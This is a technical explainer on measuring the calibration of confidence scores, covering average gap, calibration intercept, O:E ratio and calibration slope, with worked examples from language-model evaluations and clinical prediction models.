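# Calibration-in-the-large and calibration slope for confidence scores

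## Confidence scores, correctness and calibration

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a system gives as the probability that a given answer is correct. Language models can produce such a score for nearly any answer they write, and people who rely on the answers need to know how far to trust it. Two summary numbers help them judge this. Calibration-in-the-large compares average confidence with overall accuracy, and the calibration slope shows whether the scores spread too widely or too narrowly. Both come mostly from medical statistics, where researchers use them to check predicted risks of disease. They also apply to language models because the data have the same form, a list of probabilities with a record of what turned out to be true for each one.

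### Where a score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and told them to return a number from 0.0 to 1.0 with each answer. On multiple-choice questions, they asked for a probability for every option, divided each number by the total if the numbers did not add up to 1, and used the chosen option's number as the confidence score. In one example, a model picks mitochondria as the powerhouse of the cell, gives that option 0.95 and splits the remaining 0.05 among the other three.

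A score can also come from the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the possible answers are the letters A to D, a researcher can take the probabilities of those four tokens, rescale them to add up to 1 and use the highest as the score. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, describe this as the default method for questions with a fixed list of answers, since it needs no computation beyond producing the answer.

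Token probabilities are unreliable confidence scores when the model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning ends with a remark that the answer should be C, that remark makes the token C very likely, whatever the chance that C is right. For this reason, Michael and colleagues moved their planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence from the main analysis to an appendix.

Free-text answers are harder still. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point out that many different strings can express the same answer, and that the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so nobody can add up the probability of all the correct ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried several ways round this. They sampled ten answers to the same question, grouped those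 that meant the same thing, and scored the most common answer by its share of the ten. They also asked the model whether a proposed answer was true and estimated the probability that it would reply "True". Finally, they had models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", and converted the phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people.

These methods give different scores. On a test about human lifespans, Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence scores stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities were. A claim about a model's calibration is therefore a claim about both the model and the method used to get its scores.

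The right confidence score also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a score given before the model starts to reason from one given after it has answered. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. Before reasoning, 0.6 is the right score for every attempt. After answering, the model can take its particular solution into account, and a good score would be higher for the six correct solutions and lower for the four wrong ones. Unless noted otherwise, the confidence scores discussed below refer to the answer the model actually gave.

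### How an answer becomes a 1 or a 0

Checking a confidence score requires knowing whether the answer was right, so each answer gets a correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Multiple-choice answers are easy to label by comparing the chosen letter with the key. For mathematics, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic verifier that compares the final answer with the known solution.

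Free-text answers are also hard to mark. A program that compares strings will mark "the FBI" wrong if the key reads "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) give this example in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* and, like Tian and colleagues before them, use another language model as the judge. A marking method that rejects correct paraphrases lowers measured accuracy without changing the confidence scores, so the model looks more overconfident than it is.

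Calibration figures can also depend on which answers get a label. Michael and colleagues dropped responses they could not parse and 54 in which the model hedged with phrases like "maybe", then kept only the questions that every model had answered in usable form. This left 86 of the 230 questions on their law-school logic test, so the calibration figures for that test cover only those 86.

### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

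Scores are calibrated when they match the frequency of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual example: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $p$ for the score and $y$ for the correctness label, perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

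Calibration is a property of groups of answers. One wrong answer with a score of 0.8 is not evidence of bad calibration, since a fifth of answers with that score should be wrong if the scores are calibrated.

Few answers share exactly the same score, so analysts group answers into bins, such as all those with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the scores alongside it.

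A small example from Flach, in *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, makes the arithmetic visible. It concerns event probabilities (the chance that it will rain) and not confidence in an answer, but the calculation is identical. A forecaster issues eight forecasts:

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain | Forecast minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0 | 0% | +10 points |
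| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% | +3 points |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% | −10 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. It takes the gap in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ the total number of answers, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ the accuracy and mean confidence in bin $m$. For the eight forecasts, ECE is 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. Guo and colleagues took the measure from Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht's *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which used ten bins.

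ECE depends on the choice of bins. Flach shows this by changing the forecasts slightly, to 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, with the same weather. If the bins contain the first two forecasts, the next two, the next three and the last one, ECE is 0.10. If one bin contains the lower four forecasts and another the upper four, the average forecasts are 25% and 75%, which match the shares of rainy days, so ECE is zero. The effect shrinks with thousands of answers but does not vanish. Researchers also choose different bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for scores of exactly 1.

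A second limitation, which matters more here, is that ECE takes absolute values and so does not show whether scores are too high or too low. In Michael and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, had a mean confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 83% on true-or-false trivia, so it was overconfident by 10 points. On science questions its mean confidence was 87% and its accuracy 97%, so it was underconfident by 10 points. Its ECE was 0.10 in one case and 0.11 in the other.

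### Discrimination, and why it is a separate matter

Calibration concerns the level of the scores, while discrimination concerns their order, or how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that you would win. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Flach's second set of forecasts has four rainy days and four dry ones, which makes sixteen pairs. The rainy day had the higher forecast in fifteen of them, so AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

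Only the order counts. Halve every score and AUROC stays the same, while the calibration is ruined.

Scores can also be calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers 30% of questions correctly and attaches a score of 30% to every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. But right and wrong answers have identical scores, so AUROC is 0.5 and the scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. The same is true of any model that always reports its own overall accuracy. Eusebi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equally accurate models used for clinical triage. One assigns low confidence to most of its errors, so a clinician can review those cases. The other places a life-threatening case behind a routine one,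 with the same strong confidence on both.

Training can push a real model towards this constant-confidence case. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for scores that matched correctness. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. The model kept using a few high scores, shifting from one to another until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

Confidence scores can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. On simulated data, Naeini and colleagues trained a classifier that reached an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99% but had an ECE of 0.14. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that several open language models had scores that separated right from wrong answers well but had high ECE.

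Scores with equal ECE can also differ in usefulness. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three kinds of score: stated confidence, a score from the model's internal signals, and a score based on consensus in its behaviour. The researchers had committed in advance to a ranking of the three by ECE, but the results did not support it. The values were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, with differences well within chance. Resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between bins, was more than twice as high for the consensus score as for stated confidence. The pooled comparison covers somewhat different questions for each kind of score, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

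### Log-odds and logistic regression

The calibration slope is calculated on the log-odds scale, not on percentages. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its odds of being right are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of those odds.

| Confidence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
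| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds that mirror those above 50%, so 25% has log-odds of −1.10. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts log-odds $z$ back to a probability. Neural networks with a yes-or-no output use the same function to turn their raw output into a probability.

The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0 and 1. Going from 95% to 99% adds the same four points as going from 50% to 54%, but it cuts the implied errors from one in twenty to one in a hundred. In log-odds, the first step is 1.65 and the second is 0.16. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log-odds, and language models do sometimes output a confidence of 1. An analyst has to replace these scores before using the scale, for example by changing 1 to 0.99 or 0.999.

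Logistic regression estimates the probability that a label is 1. It sets the log-odds of that probability equal to $a + bx$ and chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. If $x$ is the log-odds of a model's confidence in an answer, and the label is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the fitted curve gives the expected accuracy at each level of confidence.

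Calibration-in-the-large describes whether confidence scores are right on average. It can be measured by the average gap between confidence and accuracy, or by the calibration intercept, which expresses the same kind of error in log-odds. The calibration slope measures whether the scores spread by the right amount, so that when confidence rises from 60% to 90%, accuracy rises by as much.

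## The average gap between confidence and accuracy

The plainest measure of calibration-in-the-large is mean confidence minus accuracy. If a model answers 100 questions with an average confidence of 85% and gets 75 of them right, the average gap is +10 percentage points. A positive gap means that the model is overconfident on average, and a negative gap means that it is underconfident. In symbols, with $p_i$ for the confidence score of answer $i$ and $y_i$ for its correctness label,

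$$\text{average gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

The average gap doesn't use bins, so it avoids the arbitrary choice of bins that affects ECE. It also keeps its sign, which shows whether confidence is too high or too low on average. That is why Michael and colleagues reported it alongside ECE, using a definition from psychological research on human overconfidence.

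Medical statisticians often divide instead of subtracting. The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is the number of events that happened divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities, which is the number expected if the predictions are right. For confidence scores, it is the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the scores, or 75/85 = 0.88 in the example. A ratio below 1 means that the scores are too high on average. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a ratio of 1.23 for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, while the predictions added up to only about 353.

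Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that both O/E and E/O are in use, so readers should check which ratio a paper reports. Some papers also misinterpret the ratio. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* describes an O/E above 1 as overprediction, when it means that more events happened than the model predicted.

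### The same check as a regression

The calibration intercept comes from a logistic regression of correctness on the log-odds of confidence:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(y_i = 1) = \alpha + \operatorname{logit}(p_i).$$

The analyst enters the log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p_i)$, as an offset, which means the regression fixes their coefficient at 1 instead of estimating it. It estimates only $\alpha$, the amount to add to the log-odds of every score so that the scores are right on average.

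It takes a little calculus to see why $\alpha$ is exactly zero when mean confidence equals accuracy. Write $q_i$ for the score after the shift:

$$q_i(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \operatorname{logit}(p_i))}}.$$

The regression chooses the $\alpha$ that makes the observed labels most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

$$\ell(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\,\bigr].$$

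As $\alpha$ rises, $\log q_i$ rises at the rate $1-q_i$ and $\log(1-q_i)$ falls at the rate $q_i$. A right answer therefore contributes $1-q_i$ to the derivative and a wrong answer contributes $-q_i$. Both are equal to $y_i - q_i$. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

In words, the fit shifts the scores until they add up to the number of correct answers. If $\alpha = 0$, the shifted scores are just the original ones, so zero is a solution exactly when the original scores already add up to the number correct, which is the same as an average gap of zero. There is only one solution, because every $q_i$ rises with $\alpha$ and so their sum does too. (The data must contain at least one right and one wrong answer, or no finite $\alpha$ will do.)

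The opposite signs of the two measures follow from the same equation. If the scores add up to more than the number correct, the shift must lower them, so a positive gap always goes with a negative $\alpha$.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 answers above have a confidence of 95% and the other 50 have 75%. The scores add up to 85, and 75 answers are right. With $\alpha = -0.5$ the shifted scores add up to 78.3, and with $\alpha = -1$ they add up to 70.0. The solution is $\alpha = -0.71$, which roughly halves the odds of every answer. The 95% scores become 90% and the 75% scores become 60%, so the mean is 75%.

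| Measure | Overconfident on average | Right on average | Underconfident on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | above 0 | 0 | below 0 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | below 1 | 1 | above 1 |
| Calibration intercept | below 0 | 0 | above 0 |

In the statistical language R, the *logistic_cal* function from the pmcalibration package (2025) takes the labels and scores, converts the scores to log-odds, and fits the models for both the intercept and the slope.

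Terminology varies between papers more than the calculation does. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, use "calibration in the large" for the number $\alpha$ itself, while other authors use it for the general property. A published "intercept" may also be the joint intercept, a different number that is estimated together with the slope. *High-volume cervical lymph node metastasis in papillary thyroid carcinoma* reports both for a model tested on 193 patients, with a calibration intercept of 0.835 and a joint intercept of 0.629. The mean prediction was 23.9% and the event rate was 37.8%, a gap of −13.9 points.

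### Percentage points against log-odds

The average gap and the calibration intercept always agree on the direction of the error, but they can disagree on which of two models has the larger one. Consider three models that each give the same confidence to every answer:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Average gap | O:E ratio | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | +5 points | 0.95 | −0.75 |
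| 55% | 50% | +5 points | 0.91 | −0.20 |
| 60% | 50% | +10 points | 0.83 | −0.41 |

The first two models have the same gap, but the first has an intercept almost four times as large. Its scores imply 5 errors per hundred answers and it makes 10, twice as many as expected. The second model's scores imply 45 errors per hundred and it makes 50. The third model has the largest gap, but its intercept is about half that of the first. The O:E ratio, like the gap, ranks the third model worst, but it ranks the first model best. This is because it compares observed with expected correct answers, and the same gap is a smaller proportion of these when accuracy is high.

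For small shifts there is a simple conversion between the scales:

$$\text{average gap} \approx -\alpha \times \text{the mean of } p_i(1-p_i).$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a confidence of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. A shift of 0.1 in log-odds therefore moves a score near 50% by 2.5 percentage points and a score near 95% by half a percentage point.

The calibration intercept depends on how the scores are spread as well as on their average. ADNEX had a mean prediction of about 39.5% against an event rate of 48.5%. If every woman had received a prediction of 39.5%, a shift of 0.37 in log-odds would have closed the gap. The actual intercept was 0.81. Many of the predictions were close to zero, where a shift in log-odds barely changes the percentage, so closing the nine-point gap took a larger shift. Subtracting the log-odds of mean confidence from the log-odds of accuracy therefore gives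 the calibration intercept only when all the scores are equal.

Van Calster and colleagues consider the O:E ratio easier to interpret than the intercept, and the average gap has the same advantage. Percentage points are the natural unit for estimating how many answers in a batch will be wrong. The log-odds scale is better suited to models that are right most of the time, where a gap of a few points can mean a doubling of the error rate.

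### What shifts the average

The simplest cause of a gap between average confidence and accuracy is uniform overestimation. Van Calster and colleagues simulated data in which the true probability of each event was known, then made a deliberately miscalibrated model by adding 0.75 to the log-odds of every true probability. Over 2,000 simulated datasets, the calibration intercept averaged −0.75, matching the size of the shift. The O:E ratio was 0.68. AUROC stayed at 0.746, the same as for the true probabilities, because the shift did not change the order of the predictions.

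A change in the base rate, the overall share of cases in which the event happens, can have the same effect. When an event is rare, machine learning developers often discard non-events or duplicate events until each group makes up half of the training data. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested this practice on data on ovarian tumours, of which about 19% in the training set were malignant. Without balancing, the calibration intercepts on held-out patients were 0.05 and 0.06. With balancing, they ranged from −1.32 to −1.50, which means that the models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer.

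Those numbers are close to what Bayes' rule predicts if only the base rate changes. Under the rule, a patient's odds of having the disease equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a factor for the evidence, such as age and tumour size. Changing only the base rate therefore multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which shifts their log-odds by a constant. Going from a base rate of 50% to one of 19% shifts them by −1.44. The simulations used event rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, for which the predicted intercepts are −4.6, −2.2 and −0.85. The median intercepts were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7.

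For confidence scores, the base rate is the share of questions that the model gets right, and it falls when the questions get harder. If confidence does not fall as far, the gap grows. Michael and colleagues varied difficulty while keeping the type of question fixed. Their lifespan test asked for a person's age at death and counted an answer as right if it fell within a set margin. They took the true chance of success from official life tables. With a margin of one year, the models reported an average confidence of 34.2%, and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. The gap went from about +25 points to about −11 because the true chance rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also found that the average gap for stated confidence was larger on hard tasks than on standard ones for all twelve models.

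The average gap depends on both the model and the questions. A gap of +10 points on one benchmark is weak evidence about the gap on a harder one, and the gap on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions can vary widely with the mixture.

One also can't always predict the direction of the gap from the base rate alone. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for blocked coronary arteries developed on data in which 31% of patients had the disease. In a later test in Innsbruck, 44% had it. That rise alone should make the predictions too low, but they were too high, with an intercept of −1.04. The patients also differed in other ways.

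### Development data and new data

In medical statistics, Van Calster and colleagues call calibration-in-the-large "irrelevant" at internal validation, where a model is tested on data from the same population as its development data. They call it "highly relevant" at external validation, where the model is tested on patients from another place or period.

As the equation derived above shows, fitting an ordinary logistic regression with an intercept makes the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events. The average gap on the development data is therefore zero, however poor the predictors are. On other patients from the same population it should also be near zero, apart from chance, so passing the check there tells the developer almost nothing. The reporting guidance in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* accepts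 the slope alone for internal validation, but calls for the intercept and slope alongside a calibration plot for external validation.

A model's average calibration can be very different on new data. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* reports on a model that predicts which patients will stay long in hospital after aortic repair. Its intercept was 0.005 in the internal cohort but 1.633 at another hospital, where it badly underestimated the chance of a long stay. The researchers suggest that the hospitals differed in care after surgery, discharge policy or the kind of patients referred. The size of such errors is also hard to predict. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested existing COVID-19 models on patients in low- and middle-income countries. One model had a pooled O:E ratio of 4.36, meaning that more than four times as many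 events occurred as it predicted, and another had a ratio of 0.69. A third was closer to the ideal, at 1.32, but the researchers estimated that its ratio in a new, similar setting could be anywhere from 0.35 to 4.99.

Errors of this kind change decisions. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two British models of heart disease and stroke risk in two million patients. The models discriminated about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second would select 206.

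The claim that the check is uninformative at internal validation holds only if the developers aimed at the real base rate. The balanced models of van den Goorbergh and colleagues failed the check on held-out patients from their own dataset. So did the models in *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, whose developers had also corrected for the rarity of deaths. The heart failure models' intercepts were all between −1.91 and −1.00, even though their best calibration slope, 1.087, was close to ideal.

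The average confidence that a language model states when asked is not guaranteed to match its accuracy on any data, because nobody has fitted an intercept that forces the two to match. Every test set therefore counts as new data. Recalibration makes them match on the data used for fitting. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on the 894 women, the intercept on those same women went from 0.81 to 0.00 and the O:E ratio became 1.00, as the equation requires. A gap of zero on the benchmark used to recalibrate a language model's scores is equally uninformative, so the gap needs to be measured on other questions.

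### Errors that cancel

The main weakness of all three measures is that they compare totals, in which errors of opposite sign cancel. The eight rain forecasts in the previous section average 50%, and it rained on half of the days, so the average gap and the calibration intercept are both zero. Yet three of the four forecast levels were ten points away from the share of rainy days on the days with that forecast.

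The errors need not follow any pattern. In another of their simulations, Van Calster and colleagues changed almost every true probability by four points, up or down at random. The O:E ratio stayed at 1.00 and the intercept at −0.001. A constant score equal to the overall accuracy or event rate also passes. For this reason, *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues) rejects calibration-in-the-large as a sole criterion.

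Cancellation also happens in large samples of real patients. Riley and colleagues tested a model of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The O/E ratio was 1.01 and the intercept 0.019, but the model overestimated risk for patients with predictions above 20%.

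## The calibration slope

A model that is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60% can still have an average gap of zero. The calibration slope picks up errors like these, which change as confidence rises. It comes from the regression in the previous section with one alteration. The log-odds of confidence get a coefficient of their own, and the regression estimates it instead of holding it at 1:

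$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(y_i = 1) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(p_i).$$

As before, $p_i$ is the confidence score of answer $i$ and $y_i$ is its correctness label. The coefficient $b$ is the calibration slope, and $a$ is the joint intercept. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the expected accuracy equals the stated confidence at every level.

### Cox's model

David Cox proposed this regression in 1958 in "Two further applications of a model for binary regression", published in *Biometrika*. The model was logistic regression, which he had treated at length in another paper that year. In their 1987 manuscript *Using Logistic Model Calibration to Assess the Quality of Probability Predictions*, Harrell and Lee describe the application as a way to relate "subjective probabilities" to "objective probabilities", that is, to compare what someone states with what actually happens.

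Cox described the slope as a measure of "spread", according to Stevens and Poppe (2020) in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, and did not use the word "calibration". A slope above 1 means the stated probabilities "do not vary enough", and a slope below 1 means they "vary too much". The name "calibration slope" came later, and Stevens and Poppe would like to drop it.

Harrell and Lee use log-odds because a straight line through the percentages, though simpler, can predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a model gets 45% of its answers right at a confidence of 60%, and 90% right at a confidence of 90%. The line through those two points predicts an accuracy of 105% at full confidence and −15% at a confidence of 20%. On the log-odds scale, every value of $a + bx$ converts back to a valid probability.

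The regression needs a score and a label for each answer, but no bins. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts token probabilities, stated confidence, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing as confidence signals, but a hedge needs a numerical score before it can go into the regression. Each kind of score needs its own regression.

The same holds for people. *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* fitted a separate $a$ and $b$ to each participant's probability judgments about images, then used them to correct that participant's other judgments.

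Notation varies between papers. That study uses $\alpha$ for the slope and $\beta$ for the intercept, while Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use $\gamma$ for the slope and $\log\delta$ for the intercept.

### How the fit finds a and b

The regression chooses $a$ and $b$ together, by maximum likelihood. Write $x_i$ for the log-odds of confidence and $q_i$ for the adjusted score:

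$$q_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b x_i)}}.$$

The log-likelihood has the same form as for the calibration intercept, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is again the sum of $y_i - q_i$. A small increase in $b$ raises the log-odds of each $q_i$ in proportion to $x_i$, which gives each term in the derivative an extra factor of $x_i$. At the maximum both derivatives are zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - q_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\,(y_i - q_i) = 0.$$

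The equation on the left is the condition that fixed the calibration intercept. The two equations together make the remaining errors uncorrelated with the log-odds of confidence. If the original scores already satisfy both equations, the fit returns $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which leaves the scores unchanged.

In general no formula gives the solution, as Guthrie and Franck (2024) point out in *BRcal* for their version of the model, so software searches for it numerically. Two kinds of data have no solution. If every answer has the same score, there is no variation in confidence from which to estimate a slope. If every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, the likelihood keeps rising as $b$ grows, so no finite slope maximizes it.

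### An example by hand

With only two levels of confidence, the calculation needs no software. Suppose that a model answers 200 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Log-odds of confidence | Log-odds of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

There are two unknowns and two levels, so the two equations can hold only if the adjusted scores equal the observed accuracy at both levels. The fitted line therefore goes through both points, and the slope is the rise over the run:

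$$b = \frac{\ln 3 - \ln 1.5}{\ln 9 - \ln 1.5} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 6} \approx 0.39.$$

The intercept follows from the point at 60%:

$$a = \ln 1.5 - b \ln 1.5 \approx 0.25.$$

When confidence rises from 60% to 90%, the odds of being right should rise from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6. They actually rise from 1.5 to 3, a factor of 2. The slope is the exponent x for which 6^x = 2.

With these values, a score of 75% corresponds to an expected accuracy of 66%, and a score of 99% to one of 88%. No answer in the data had a score of 99%, so the 88% is an extrapolation of the fitted line. The model is overconfident by 7.5 points on average, and its calibration intercept is −0.42. The joint intercept of +0.25 does not measure average confidence.

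### What a score of 90% means at different slopes

Taking exponentials of both sides turns the regression into a rule about odds:

$$\text{odds of being right} = e^{a} \times (\text{odds implied by the score})^{b}.$$

The slope is thus an exponent. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, the true odds are the square root of the stated odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1 and a score of 90% means 75%. Harrell and Lee use the same values as their example of predictions that are too extreme. The table gives the expected accuracy for several slopes, with $a = 0$ throughout:

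| Calibration slope | Score of 60% | Score of 75% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 45% | 37% | 25% |

When the slope is 1, a user can trust the differences between scores. The scores may still be too high or too low overall, because adding a constant to the log-odds of every score changes $a$ but not $b$.

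When the slope is between 0 and 1, accuracy rises with the score, but by less than the difference in scores would imply. A user who switches from an answer marked 60% to one marked 90% gains less accuracy than expected. The documentation of the R package CalibrationCurves gives a simulated example in which a logistic regression fitted to 1,000 cases had a slope of 0.82 on 500 new ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.98.

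When the slope is above 1, the scores are not extreme enough. Guthrie and Franck give an example using event probabilities from the US website FiveThirtyEight, which forecast 868 ice hockey games in the 2020–21 season. The forecast chance of a home win ranged from 26% to 78%. The fitted slope is 1.40, which turns 78% into about 85% and 26% into about 18%.

A slope of 0 means that the scores carry no information that a straight line in log-odds can capture. The fit then predicts the overall accuracy for every answer. When Guthrie and Franck replaced the hockey forecasts with random numbers, the fit pulled all of them close to 53%, the share of games the home team won.

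A negative slope means that higher scores go with lower accuracy, so an answer marked 90% is less likely to be right than one marked 60%. In one of Harrell and Lee's examples, events predicted at 25% and 75% happen 75% and 25% of the time, respectively, and the slope is −1.

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true probability of every event and can fit the slope to those probabilities instead of right-or-wrong labels. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) does this, which removes the noise that comes from each outcome being only 0 or 1. The equation and the meaning of $b$ stay the same.

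### The crossing point

If the slope is not 1, the fitted curve meets the diagonal of perfect calibration at exactly one level of confidence between 0 and 1. At that level the adjusted log-odds equal the original ones:

$$x = a + bx \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x^{*} = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

In the example, $0.25/0.61$ gives log-odds of 0.41, or a probability of 60%, which matches the model's accuracy at that confidence.

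The crossing point also shows which scores are too high. Subtracting $x$ from $a + bx$ gives the error at any level of confidence, in log-odds:

$$(a + bx) - x = (1-b)(x^{*} - x).$$

With a slope below 1, the right-hand side is negative for scores above the crossing point, which are overconfident, and positive for scores below it, which are underconfident. With a slope above 1, the signs reverse. For the hockey forecasts, $a$ is −0.056 and the crossing point is 53.5%, so forecasts above that level were too low and those below it were too high.

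Medical papers, such as Austin and Steyerberg's *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics* (2019), often describe a slope below 1 as meaning that high risks are overestimated and low risks underestimated. This description fits when the predictions lie on both sides of the crossing point. In the worked example, every score is at least 60%, so none is underconfident.

The formula becomes unstable when the slope is close to 1, because the denominator is close to zero. With $a = 0.05$, a slope of 0.98 puts the crossing point at 92% and a slope of 1.02 puts it at 8%, although the two fitted curves are almost the same. If the slope is exactly 1, the curve has no crossing point unless $a$ is also 0, in which case the whole curve lies on the diagonal.

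The psychologists Zhang and Maloney write the same line in terms of its slope and crossing point, as *Probabilistic Inference* explains, but they use it in the opposite direction, with the probability given to a person as the input and the weight the person puts on it as the output. A slope below 1 in that literature therefore means people's weights vary too little.

### Three tests

An estimated slope will rarely be exactly 1 even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, so analysts test whether the difference from 1 could be due to chance. Miller, Langefeld and colleagues (1993), in *Validation of Probabilistic Predictions*, extended a set of tests for logistic prediction models to probabilistic predictions of any kind, and published programs to compute them. The tests require only the scores and the labels, so they can be used for a language model.

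The tests compare three versions of the regression, and *R/logistic_cal.R*, the source code of the pmcalibration function mentioned earlier, fits all three. One version takes the scores as they stand, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Another shifts them, with $a$ free and $b$ held at 1. The last shifts and stretches them, with both parameters free. Each version has a log-likelihood, which is closer to zero the better it fits. For the 200 answers in the example they are:

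| Version | a | b | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as they stand | 0 | 1 | −132.8 |
| Shifted | −0.42 | 1 | −129.5 |
| Shifted and stretched | 0.25 | 0.39 | −123.5 |

The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of a larger model and a simpler version of it. If the simpler model is correct, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter in the larger model.

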